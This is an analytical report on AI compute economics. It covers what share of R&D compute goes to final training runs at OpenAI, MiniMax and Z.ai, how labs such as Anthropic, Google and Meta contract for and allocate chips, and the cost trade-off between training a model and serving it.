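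The $5 billion estimate of OpenAI's research spending depends on Epoch AI's assumed two-year amortization schedule. Without amortization, the total would be $4 billion and the final-run share 12%. With a three-year schedule, they would be $6 billion and 8%. The choice of which models to count by release date has a larger effect, because GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the estimated spending on final runs. If it had come out too late for the sample, OpenAI's share would have been under 2%. A single year's share therefore depends as much on when a company releases its models as on how it does research.

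The estimates are also shares of spending, and final runs' share of operations may be higher. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs, since chips sit idle between runs or while researchers diagnose a failure. If experiments achieved half the utilisation of final runs at the same price per chip-hour, final runs would account for about 18% of operations at OpenAI and 37% at MiniMax. Final runs would reach half of operations at MiniMax only if the utilisation of everything else were below 30% of the final runs' level.

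The cost of reinforcement learning is harder to estimate, because its utilisation is low and uncertain. The main text of Denain and Wu gives a utilisation of 5 to 20%, while their appendix gives 1 to 10%. The geometric midpoints are 10% and about 3%, so an operation in reinforcement learning costs about three times as much under the appendix's range. Using the appendix's range instead of the main text's raises a model's estimated training cost by 23% if reinforcement learning accounts for 5% of its operations, and by nearly 80% if it accounts for 20%. An increase of 80% would raise the share of research spending that goes to final training runs to 22% for Z.ai and about 40% for MiniMax, both still less than half.

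The reported intervals allow for some of this. In each of 50,000 simulations, Denain and Wu draw one utilisation rate and one price and apply them to all of a company's models. This is cautious because, if each model had its own draw, high and low values would partly cancel and the interval would be narrower than the evidence justifies.

No single one of these corrections would make final runs the larger part of R&D compute, and OpenAI's share is well below half. The conclusion is less certain for MiniMax, because several errors in the same direction could bring its share close to half. The bigger limitation is the sample, which covers three companies, includes no data from after 2025, and leaves out Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

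### GPT-5 and the growth of reinforcement learning

The share may have fallen at OpenAI in 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5, OpenAI's next flagship model, very probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. Over the same period, OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion to about $9 billion.

The reason was a change in post-training. Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then they learned to use reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that these techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a hypothetical model needs $200 million of pre-training, about half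 the GPT-4.5 estimate above, and $2 million of post-training under the old approach. Under the new one, it needs only $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new post-training techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI argues that it lacked the time and the compute for experiments. Scaling up reinforcement learning requires many tests, each of which takes more compute on a larger model, and training tasks that take time to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. OpenAI therefore scaled post-training on a smaller model as far as it could. On this account, the number of experiments OpenAI could run limited the size of its final training run.

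If GPT-5's final run cost no more than GPT-4.5's, it took at most about 4% of the projected $9 billion in R&D compute spending. That figure leaves out the other models OpenAI released that year. To keep the share at 9.6%, OpenAI would have had to spend about $860 million on final runs, or at least about $1 billion if total spending was no less than the $10.59 billion that OpenAI paid Microsoft under the heading of R&D compute.

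Epoch AI did not expect this pattern to last. Post-training was cheap to scale in 2025 because it started from a low level. In the illustration above, multiplying the $2 million of post-training by ten raises the cost of the run from $22 million to $40 million, and multiplying it by ten again raises the cost to $220 million. Epoch AI mentions an estimate that this kind of compute could grow tenfold every four months, at which rate both steps would take eight months. R&D budgets grow much more slowly, so the final-run share could rise quickly for a while.

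Some evidence from 2026 suggests that reinforcement learning runs have grown. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, describe the leading developers as intent on scaling them. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, reports that the software company Cursor used more compute to post-train its coding model Composer 1.5 than had gone into pre-training the base model. Both stages are part of the final run, so this comparison doesn't show how the run compared with Cursor's experiments. Epoch AI, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, considers the data on scaling limited and judges that developers have probably become more efficient at reinforcement learning since the first reasoning models. More efficient training would let them get the same improvement from a smaller run.

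Other uses of R&D compute have grown as well. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. This use adds to R&D compute but not to any final run. Larger reinforcement learning runs also need larger preparatory experiments, so both can grow without changing the share of spending that goes to final runs.

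Of the three companies in the sample, only MiniMax has published relevant accounts for 2026. Its R&D expenses rose to $296.9 million from $124.3 million a year earlier, mainly because of cloud services for training, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). If those services made up 79% of R&D expenses, as they did in the first nine months of 2025, they cost about $235 million. To keep the final-run share at 22.6%, MiniMax would have had to spend $53 million on final runs in six months, compared with about $41 million for all the models it released in 2025. It may well have spent that much, since it released a new flagship, MiniMax M3, during the period, but the accounts do not separate final runs from experiments.

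Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on R&D compute in the first half of 2026. For final training runs to make up half of that, they would have had to cost about $3 billion, more than seven times the estimate for GPT-4.5. This is possible if spending on final runs has grown as fast as budgets have, but nobody has published an estimate of Anthropic's final runs that would confirm it.

### Whether followers need fewer experiments

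A company behind the frontier can learn from the leaders which ideas work, so it should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of its R&D compute on final training runs. MiniMax's 22.6%, compared with OpenAI's 9.6%, fits this prediction. Z.ai's 12.3% doesn't clearly fit it, although Z.ai also had less reason than OpenAI to explore every idea itself.

Followers can learn from researchers who talk to each other and change employers, and they can reconstruct a method from what a company publishes. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1. DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, perhaps a tenth of what o1 took,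 though the figure for o1 is a guess.

A follower can also train its model on a leader's outputs, which people in the industry loosely call distillation. Anthropic accuses MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Epoch AI thinks these could have contained about 100 billion tokens, or pieces of words, and that about 4 billion are enough to transfer much of R1's reasoning ability to a smaller model. It tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability severalfold.

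Followers that use these shortcuts still have to do a good deal of experimenting. A company that knows reasoning models are possible must still find out which training tasks and settings produce one, and even if it learns a rival's method on the day of release, it needs months for a new training run. Epoch AI adds that a follower can't get all of its reasoning ability from another model's outputs. It probably has to build and test its own reinforcement learning system. Leaders also read what followers publish and can copy them.

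The comparison between MiniMax and the other two companies depends heavily on the cost of its video model, Hailuo 02. If the model cost $5 million, the bottom of its interval, MiniMax's share was about 15%, not far from Z.ai's. If it cost $51 million, the share was about 41%. The catch-up argument is meant to explain a difference between the companies that is smaller than this uncertainty. The figures also cover different periods. OpenAI's is for 2024, before most of the growth in reinforcement learning, while most of the spending in the other two is from 2025. MiniMax also divides a small budget among text, video and speech, which each need their own models.

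The final-run share would be hard to interpret even with a much larger sample. Copying reduces the cost of experiments, which raises the share, but distillation can also reduce the cost of the final run, which lowers it. A follower that halved both costs would have the same share as the leader while spending half as much. Total R&D spending on models of similar ability would be a better test. By that measure, Z.ai could be benefiting a great deal from the leaders even though its 12.3% share is close to OpenAI's.

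## How companies divide a shared stock of chips

The shares estimated so far result from decisions that companies make on different timescales. Companies sign contracts for capacity a year or more before they use it, set budgets for research teams and products over months, and move chips between jobs within a day when demand jumps. The faster decisions mostly correct errors in the slower ones, and they usually cost more or interrupt other work.

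### Buying capacity before the demand exists

Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to a Tom's Hardware report on the company's share-sale filing. At that lead time, it would have placed orders between September 2024 and March 2025 for chips that arrived in March 2026. Its revenue then grew from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Serving costs rose only about 2.3 times, so Anthropic's forecast of the chips it needed could have been off by much less than revenue growth alone would imply. Even so, the company says customers have consistently wanted more than it could supply.

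Most of the wait comes before the chips arrive, while suppliers find sites, power and hardware. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, needed about three months to install hardware after delivery in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year, according to Epoch AI. A single contract can also add a lot to a developer's capacity. In October 2025 Google agreed to provide Anthropic with well over a gigawatt by 2026, including up to a million of Google's own chips, according to Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025). If Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, as OpenAI estimated, the deal equaled more than 70% of its existing capacity.

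Suppliers want commitments in return. A draft of the filing put Anthropic's planned spending with six partners at $518 billion or more, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. The main contracts that Tom's Hardware lists from the public version have quite different exit terms.

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave early? |
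|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google-designed chips) | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Only after a default |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach and fails to remedy it |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits such a breach |
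| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Only after such a breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as missed delivery targets |

Anthropic owes Google and Amazon a minimum payment whether or not it uses the chips, so leaving a chip idle saves it almost nothing. The cost of giving that chip to research for an hour is therefore the revenue it could have earned from customers in that hour, which is close to zero when few customers are online.

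Some of the capacity under contract may never arrive. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), $213.8 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as a supplier finding finance. Only $4.3 billion of that is part of the $69.8 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic's supply for those twelve months is therefore fairly firm, while its plans for later years depend more on other companies.

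Anthropic is also trying to delay part of the decision. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a programme, Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land and power and run the data centres, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment. Cape Fear Advisors reports that Anthropic secures data-centre capacity early but delays committing to chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain". This lets the company wait until it knows more about whether it will need chips for large training runs or for serving customers.

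### Setting budgets for research and products

Contracts fix roughly how many chips a company will have, and its leaders then decide how to divide them. Anthropic does not disclose how it makes this decision, but CNN Chile reports that the company's amended filing describes assigning shared capacity to wherever it is most productive. That principle is hard to apply because an hour of chip time spent serving customers produces known revenue, while an experiment may produce nothing or may improve every later model.

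In a podcast interview in October 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, decided the overall split between research and products. He said the chief scientist and the head of research divided research's share among projects, and a small operations team found chips for new projects, largely by taking them from projects that were winding down.

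A reader of the newsletter ChinaTalk described a similar system in a comment on an interview with Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing policy, who had said that more compute for research meant less for deployment. According to the reader, leading companies give each research team a budget in advance, and the teams queue enough experiments to keep their chips busy nearly all the time, so research and serving do not trade off from hour to hour as easily as Heim suggested. One reader's comment is weak evidence, but it agrees with Brockman's account that leaders set the main split and teams work within it.

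A company can also give teams fixed budgets within a shared pool. Scheduling software can guarantee each team a certain number of chips, lend out any that the team leaves idle, and take them back when the team needs them. But if research teams keep their queues full, they have few idle chips to lend, and giving a product more capacity means stopping or delaying an experiment.

Altman published an order of priority for OpenAI's computing capacity in August 2025, after the launch of GPT-5 increased demand. OpenAI would first give paying ChatGPT users more usage than they had before the launch. It would then meet demand from software developers up to the capacity it had already allocated to them, improve the free version of ChatGPT, and only after that take on new demand from developers. He also expected the company's fleet of chips to roughly double within five months. The list doesn't mention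 research, which is consistent with OpenAI budgeting research compute separately, though Altman was writing for customers and had no particular reason to mention it.

### OpenAI's promise to alignment research

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which was to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. The company said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this work over the following four years.

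The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after forming it. Leike wrote on X that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported later that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never given it anything close to 20% and had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

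The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and none of what the company bought later. If the team had received a fifth of OpenAI's estimated 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and kept them, its share of the fleet would have fallen to about 5% by the end of 2024 and 1.2% by the end of 2025. On a narrower reading, OpenAI owed the team a fifth of one year's computing, spread over four years, which is about 5,000 H100-equivalents at a time, or 0.3% of the fleet at the end of 2025. The promise would be larger if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, as it could.

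On either reading, keeping the promise would have taken only a small share of OpenAI's chips by 2025. In the first year, 20,000 chips were a fifth of everything the company had, and the team dissolved before that share shrank. If Anthropic spends less with Google than their supply contract requires, it must pay Google the difference. OpenAI's promise, by contrast, did not define the unit of compute or set a schedule, and nobody outside the company had the right to check it or the power to enforce it.

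### When demand exceeds the plan

A developer that runs short of capacity for customers can ration access or take compute from research. In February 2025, OpenAI initially released GPT-4.5 only to subscribers on its most expensive plan. Altman said the company had run out of chips and would add tens of thousands the following week, then extend access to cheaper plans. A month later, OpenAI temporarily limited use of a new image generator in ChatGPT because demand was so high. Altman said in an interview that OpenAI had also borrowed compute from research and slowed down other features, but OpenAI did not say how many chips it moved or for how long.

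Companies can also switch chips from inference to training. In the ChinaTalk interview, Heim wondered whether companies ran experiments at night, when fewer people used ChatGPT. Anthropic did something similar with Project Rainier, a group of Amazon data centres holding a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Albergotti (2025) reports in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* that most of the chips ran inference, but Anthropic used some for training in the evening and paused the training during the day, when inference work increased. A training run can be paused because the software regularly saves the model's parameters and can restart from the last saved copy.

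This nightly switch may not change the overall division much. Albergotti does not say what share of the chips were switched. If a fifth of them were switched for ten hours a night, training gained about 8% of Rainier's chip-hours. The gain would still be worthwhile, since Anthropic was paying for the chips anyway.

Once rationing and borrowing reach their limits, a developer can rent more capacity at short notice. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on such capacity in the third quarter of 2026, about half of its compute bill. If this capacity cost twice as much per chip as long-term capacity, it provided only about a third of the chips Anthropic paid for. Anthropic's compute spending rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue in a single quarter, and Cape Fear Advisors reports that the company attributes this rise partly to the short-notice rentals.

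Much of this short-term compute probably came from SpaceX, which owns the AI developer SpaceXAI. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and part of the larger Colossus 2 nearby. SpaceX later reported third-quarter revenue of $5.03 billion from one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors notes that this is close to Anthropic's own figure of $5.0 billion, but does not treat the match as proof.

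SpaceX's contracts show that getting chips quickly can be expensive. From October 2026 Google is renting 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI presumes that these are Nvidia Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, which makes the price about $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour. Three-year contracts cost $1.30 to $1.60 in an August 2025 survey, and Epoch AI reports that chip rental prices had risen by about 30% in 2026 by May. Even after adjusting for that rise, Google is paying more than twice the three-year contract price, though its fee may cover extra equipment or services. Anthropic's initial fee was $1.25 billion a month. That is less than $6.10 per H100-equivalent per hour, because the fee also covered an unknown part of Colossus 2 that this calculation leaves out.

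Anthropic plans to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as its own data centres open, but its agreements with SpaceX have grown. The draft filing that Reuters saw in September put them at up to $84.5 billion, and the public filing four weeks later put them at up to $120.5 billion.

### Why some chips cannot change jobs

Not all of a developer's chips work equally well for both research and serving. Chips from different makers need different software, and a program tuned for Nvidia's chips may run slowly or not at all on Google's or Amazon's. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. To place each job on a suitable chip, it built what its filing calls a "proprietary orchestration layer", which took "years of significant investment", Forlini reports. This software makes it easier to move jobs between chips, but a company without anything similar would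 have to rewrite much of its code to move a job.

The network between chips also limits how a developer can divide them. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on one model and exchange results after every step, so a slow connection anywhere can hold up all of them. Serving customers demands less of the network because each copy of a model runs on a small group of chips that rarely needs to communicate with other groups. A developer can therefore split a training cluster into small groups for serving fairly easily, but combining small groups in distant buildings into one training cluster would make training much slower. Those groups could still run small experiments or generate attempts for reinforcement learning, so the limit applies mainly to large training runs.

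Location and customer contracts also limit how a developer can divide its chips. Some business customers require the developer to process their data in a particular country, and others pay for capacity that it must keep available.

Cloud companies also control part of the capacity. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's or Google's platform, the cloud company runs the model on chips that Anthropic may be unable to reassign to research. Epoch AI estimates that such use accounted for roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. In the first half of 2026 the share was about 13%, assuming that cloud marketplaces made up 48% of Anthropic's serving costs, as they did of its revenue, and that those costs were all compute. OpenAI likewise did not control the chips on which Microsoft hosted its models, so it could not have moved them to research.

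Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent chips to Anthropic but also sell AI models that compete with Claude, and Anthropic warns investors that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (RTTNews, 2026) cites reports, based on a leaked draft of the filing, that Anthropic was already struggling to get enough capacity from these companies. Long contracts offer some protection, but only for capacity Anthropic has already reserved.

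### Labs inside larger companies

At Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX, the AI lab competes for chips with both its own products and the parent company's other businesses. The clearest public figure comes from Google, whose chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute would go to its cloud business in 2025 and just over half in 2026. It is not clear whether she was measuring power, money or computing speed.

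Her figure does not separate research from serving customers. Google counts most business use of its Gemini models under Cloud, while the other half includes Google DeepMind's research, consumer versions of Gemini, and systems for advertising, search and maps. Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's total by guessing the lab's share of each half. Its median guesses, 35% of the Cloud half and 57% of the other, imply the following division for the end of 2025.

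| Use of Google's AI compute | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Renting chips to outside customers and running other developers' models | 32.5% |
| Gemini for business customers | 17.5% |
| DeepMind research and consumer Gemini | 28.5% |
| Advertising, search, maps and other internal uses | 21.5% |

The rows for Gemini and DeepMind add up to 46% of the total, with a 90% interval of 32% to 67%. The decimals come from multiplying guesses, so they do not indicate precision.

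Some of Epoch AI's other evidence points to a higher share. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone took roughly 40% of Google's compute. Since Cloud takes half, that would leave only about a tenth for consumer Gemini and every other internal system. Google also spent $16.76 billion in 2025 on an accounting category that is mainly shared AI research, not far below OpenAI's $19.18 billion for R&D. Epoch AI takes this as weak evidence that DeepMind's research used about a million H100-equivalents at the end of the year. That is slightly more than the 28.5% in the table, which also has to cover consumer Gemini. But Google has many profitable uses for its other chips, and either estimate could be too high.

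Meta divides its chips between Meta Superintelligence Labs, which develops its frontier models, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements for its users. Those systems are also large AI models, and they support an advertising business worth more than $200 billion a year. In the middle of 2025, commentators on a podcast guessed that these systems used 50 to 60% of Meta's chips. SemiAnalysis attributed to the lab about half of the compute Meta added that year. Epoch AI uses a median of 51% for the lab's share, with a 90% interval of 33% to 80%, which it calls rough.

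Meta's statements do not narrow this range much. Early in 2025 it said that most of its capital spending for the year would go to its core business, but some of its capital spending had nothing to do with AI. In one of Epoch AI's examples, AI accounts for 70% of capital spending and the core business for 51%. If all the non-AI spending went to the core business, the AI systems for posts and advertisements would take only 21% of capital spending, or 30% of the AI part. Later in 2025 Meta hired heavily for the lab, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised the lab "by far the greatest compute per researcher". The lab's share has probably risen since, but Meta has not published a figure.

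On an earnings call in January 2026, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that the company gave new chips first to its own Copilot products, then to its research and development teams, and then gave what remained to customers of Azure, its cloud business. She added that Azure's growth rate, reported as 39% for the quarter, would have been above 40% if Azure had received all the AI chips that came online in the previous two quarters. This implies that outside customers wait when chips are short, rather than Microsoft's researchers. Hood did not say how many chips each group received.

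SpaceX has gone furthest in renting out capacity that its own lab could have used. Epoch AI estimated that the Colossus data centres had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, with about 1.1 million left for SpaceXAI after SpaceX rented out Colossus 1. Google's contract covers another 280,000 from October, and a smaller contract with the developer Reflection AI covers perhaps 45,000, assuming Reflection pays the same rate as Google.

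Anthropic's payments are due to reach about $3.1 billion a month by December 2026, enough to rent between 700,000 and 940,000 H100-equivalents at the two hourly prices calculated above. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 alone to reach 1.8 million by early 2027, which would bring the total for the two data centres to about 2.1 million. If all the chips SpaceX rents out are in these data centres, it will be renting out between half and three-fifths of that total. SpaceXAI would still have more chips than Epoch AI estimates it had at the end of 2025. SpaceX can end the Anthropic agreements on 90 days' notice, so it could take back the first of the chips Anthropic rents for its own lab as early as April 2027.

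## The cost trade-off between training a model and serving it

The best division of compute between research and serving customers depends partly on an engineering trade-off. A developer can get answers of a given quality by training its model more or by using more compute for each answer. Which is cheaper depends on how many answers customers will want.

### Two ways to pay for the same quality

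A developer that expects many customers can train a smaller model for longer. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for every token of text, while running the finished model takes about 2. A smaller model therefore takes less compute to run, and more training data can make up for its size. In 2022, DeepMind researchers published the best-known rule for choosing a model's size, along with a model called Chinchilla. Using their rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter gives the best model for a fixed amount of training compute, but the rule doesn't account for the compute needed to run that model.

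*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) calculates the model size and amount of training data that minimize the total compute for training and serving, given a target quality and an expected number of tokens served. For example, a developer that wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens could train a 7-billion-parameter model on more data. This would take about 0.7 × 10²² more operations in training but 2.4 × 10²² fewer in serving, reducing total compute by 17%.

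Developers already train models on far more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 small models on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter and found that quality kept improving, though more slowly than formulas fitted to shorter runs predict.

The alternative is to use more compute on each answer. A model can reason for longer, or it can make several attempts and have a program pick the best. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimates how far such techniques can shift compute between training and use while keeping quality constant. The paper predates reasoning models.

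| Technique | Largest change in training compute | Largest change in compute per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, more training data | 16-fold | 5-fold |
| Removing unneeded parameters (pruning) | about 10-fold | about 10-fold |
| Searching ahead in board games | 40-fold | 40-fold |
| Many attempts, costly to check | 10-fold | 28-fold |
| Many attempts, cheap to check | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |

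The last row applies to tasks such as writing a program that must pass automatic tests. Villalobos and Atkinson have low confidence in it because they extrapolated over twice the range of their data. For most other tasks, they expect a combination of techniques to save at most a factor of 100 to 1,000.

### Finding the cheapest mix

Let T be the compute used to train a model, N the number of answers it gives over its lifetime, and i the compute used per answer. Suppose quality depends on T^α · i^β, where the exponents α and β measure how much each kind of compute contributes. The developer wants to minimize total compute, T + N·i, while keeping quality constant.

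Increasing training by 1% costs 0.01 × T. It lets the developer cut compute per answer by about α/β percent without losing quality, which saves 0.01 × (α/β) × N·i. If the saving is larger than the cost, the developer should train more, and if it is smaller, the developer should train less. The total is lowest when the two are equal:

T / (N·i) = α/β

Calculus gives the same result. If the product has the constant value K, then i = (K/T^α)^(1/β). Setting the derivative of the total with respect to T to zero gives 1 − (α/β) × N·i/T = 0.

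If the exponents are equal, the developer should use as much compute for training as for serving, regardless of N, the number of answers it expects to give. Both budgets grow with the square root of N. The table shows how they change when N rises a hundredfold, in arbitrary units of compute.

| | Original demand | 100 times the demand, same model | 100 times the demand, cheapest mix |
|---|---|---|---|
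| Answers | 1 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| Training | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Compute per answer | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| Serving | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 200 | 10,100 | 2,000 |

In the mix that uses the least compute, training and serving each grow tenfold and compute per answer falls to a tenth, so the company gives a hundred times as many answers with ten times the compute. Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Train once, deploy many* that AI in general has increasing returns of this kind, with a doubling of compute more than doubling output. With equal exponents, a doubling would produce four times as many answers of the same quality.

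The result holds for whatever cost the developer minimises. A company that wants the smallest bill should equalise the dollars it spends on training and serving, rather than the operations. The two measures can differ a lot because hardware utilisation varies. Sardana and colleagues cite utilisation of 40 to 60% for training, but as low as 1% for generating text. In one of their cases, with 2 trillion tokens of demand, a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model takes 1.3% more operations than the best alternative but costs 36% more.

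### How the equal-spending argument arose

Villalobos and Atkinson noted that serving a popular model over its lifetime often costs much more than training it. Ege Erdil argued in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* (2024) that this imbalance should not last, because a company could save money by training more. He cited Sam Altman's remark that OpenAI generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. At the time, developers trained models on roughly 10 trillion tokens, each of which cost about three times as much to process as a served token, so the two costs seemed similar.

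Erdil based the exponents on a rule of thumb from Villalobos and Atkinson that cutting either training or inference compute tenfold requires somewhat more than a tenfold increase in the other. He simplified this to an even exchange. If α were twice β, training should get two-thirds of the total compute. The exponents would have to differ tenfold for the best split to give one side ten times as much as the other, and he saw no evidence of that.

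By this argument, companies have good reason to avoid very lopsided spending but little reason to prefer an even split to 60:40. With equal exponents, a 60:40 split costs 2% more than an even one for the same quality and number of answers. The extra cost is 9% at 70:30, 25% at 80:20 and 67% at 90:10.

Erdil considered it most likely to fail if developers ran out of ways to make serving cheaper. Once a model is as small as it can be without losing quality, further training no longer reduces the cost of each answer, and serving can become most of the total cost.

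### Reasoning models and reinforcement learning

Reasoning models now provide some evidence on the exponents. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To score 70%, a model trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens, while one trained with a tenth as many operations needed 1.6 million tokens, about 14 times as many. MIRI describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times, but its token counts give about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

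If both models use the same compute per token, these counts imply that training should get 54% of the total. But the model with less training is probably smaller and uses less compute per token. If model size grows with the square root of training compute, as under the Chinchilla rule, the smaller model uses about a third as much per token, and training's share drops to 40%. Both figures are close to an even split, but they rest on one benchmark.

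Reinforcement learning trades off against inference at a different rate from pre-training. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), compared published charts for OpenAI's reasoning models and concluded that matching the benefit of 100 times more inference compute takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Combining this with earlier estimates for pre-training, he estimated that increasing pre-training compute 100-fold has about the same effect as increasing inference compute 1,000-fold or reinforcement learning compute 1,000,000-fold.

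If the formula uses these ratios and treats each kind of compute as a separate factor, spending should be proportional to the exponents, which are in the ratio 3:2:1. Pre-training would get half of the total, serving a third and reinforcement learning a sixth, so training as a whole would get two-thirds.

Scaling up reinforcement learning was good value while it still made up a small part of the cost of training. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning from OpenAI's o1 to o3 added only about 9% to the total cost of training and improved performance as much as tripling the length of every answer would have.

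Epoch AI objects that Ord read the slopes from a few points on charts without numbers on the horizontal axis. It also cites a study in which a better algorithm more than doubled the gain from additional reinforcement learning. Doubling that exponent would raise training's share only from 67% to 71%, so the uncertainty matters less for the overall division of compute than for the future of reinforcement learning.

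A more serious problem for the formula is that reinforcement learning can complement longer answers as well as substitute for them. Epoch AI points out that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks that no amount of inference made possible before, and that it often works by making longer answers useful. In one of Ord's examples, it let a model make good use of about 30 times as many tokens. A company that does more reinforcement learning may therefore also spend more per answer, to reach a quality it couldn't otherwise offer.

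Customers also give newer models larger jobs. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from spending more compute on the same job. In the formula, a job ten times as large is better treated as ten answers than as one answer that uses more compute.

More formal work covers parts of the problem. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) jointly choose a model's size, amount of training data and number of attempts per question. They fitted their formulas to 106 models with up to 901 million parameters and found that repeated attempts favour smaller models trained on much more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends. But they set the training and inference budgets separately in advance, so their method can't show how to divide money between the two. *Understanding Reasoning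 from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) identifies a similar gap in scaling research, where studies of pre-training take the model's later use as given and studies of post-training take the pre-trained model as given.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers one model, while most R&D compute goes to experiments that don't belong to any single model. If researchers find a better way to order training data, the company can use it in every later model, so the savings across those models justify the cost of finding it. The formula could include experiments as another factor. If their exponent equalled those of final training and serving, each of the three would get a third of the total, and R&D, which covers experiments and final training, would get two-thirds. Nobody has published an estimate of the exponent for experiments.

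Growth also raises R&D's share in any one year, because a company trains a model before serving it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a simplified example in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A model costs $1 billion to train and, the next year, $1 billion to serve. Training and serving cost the same over the model's life, but in that second year the company also spends $10 billion training the next model, so training takes 91% of the year's compute spending.

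More generally, if each model costs as much to serve as to train, and spending grows by a factor g between the two, training's share of spending in a given year is g/(1 + g). Amodei said compute was growing threefold a year. At that rate, training's share is 63% if serving comes six months after training and 75% if it comes a year after. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, also relies on growth in compute when it assumes that the latest increases account for most of the training compute used to date.

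A shorter product life need not change the ratio of training to serving spending if the developer expects it. If a model will last half as long and give half as many answers, the cheapest training and serving budgets both fall by 29%. The ratio changes if the model becomes obsolete unexpectedly. A developer that planned to spend equally on both but replaced the model halfway through its planned use would have spent two-thirds of the total on training. Serving can also become cheaper than planned. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year.

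Competition makes early replacement more likely. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that customers pay for how good a model is relative to others, so a rival's progress reduces the value of a company's existing models. Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Amodei that if a developer stopped training, it would be profitable for two months and then lose its margins.

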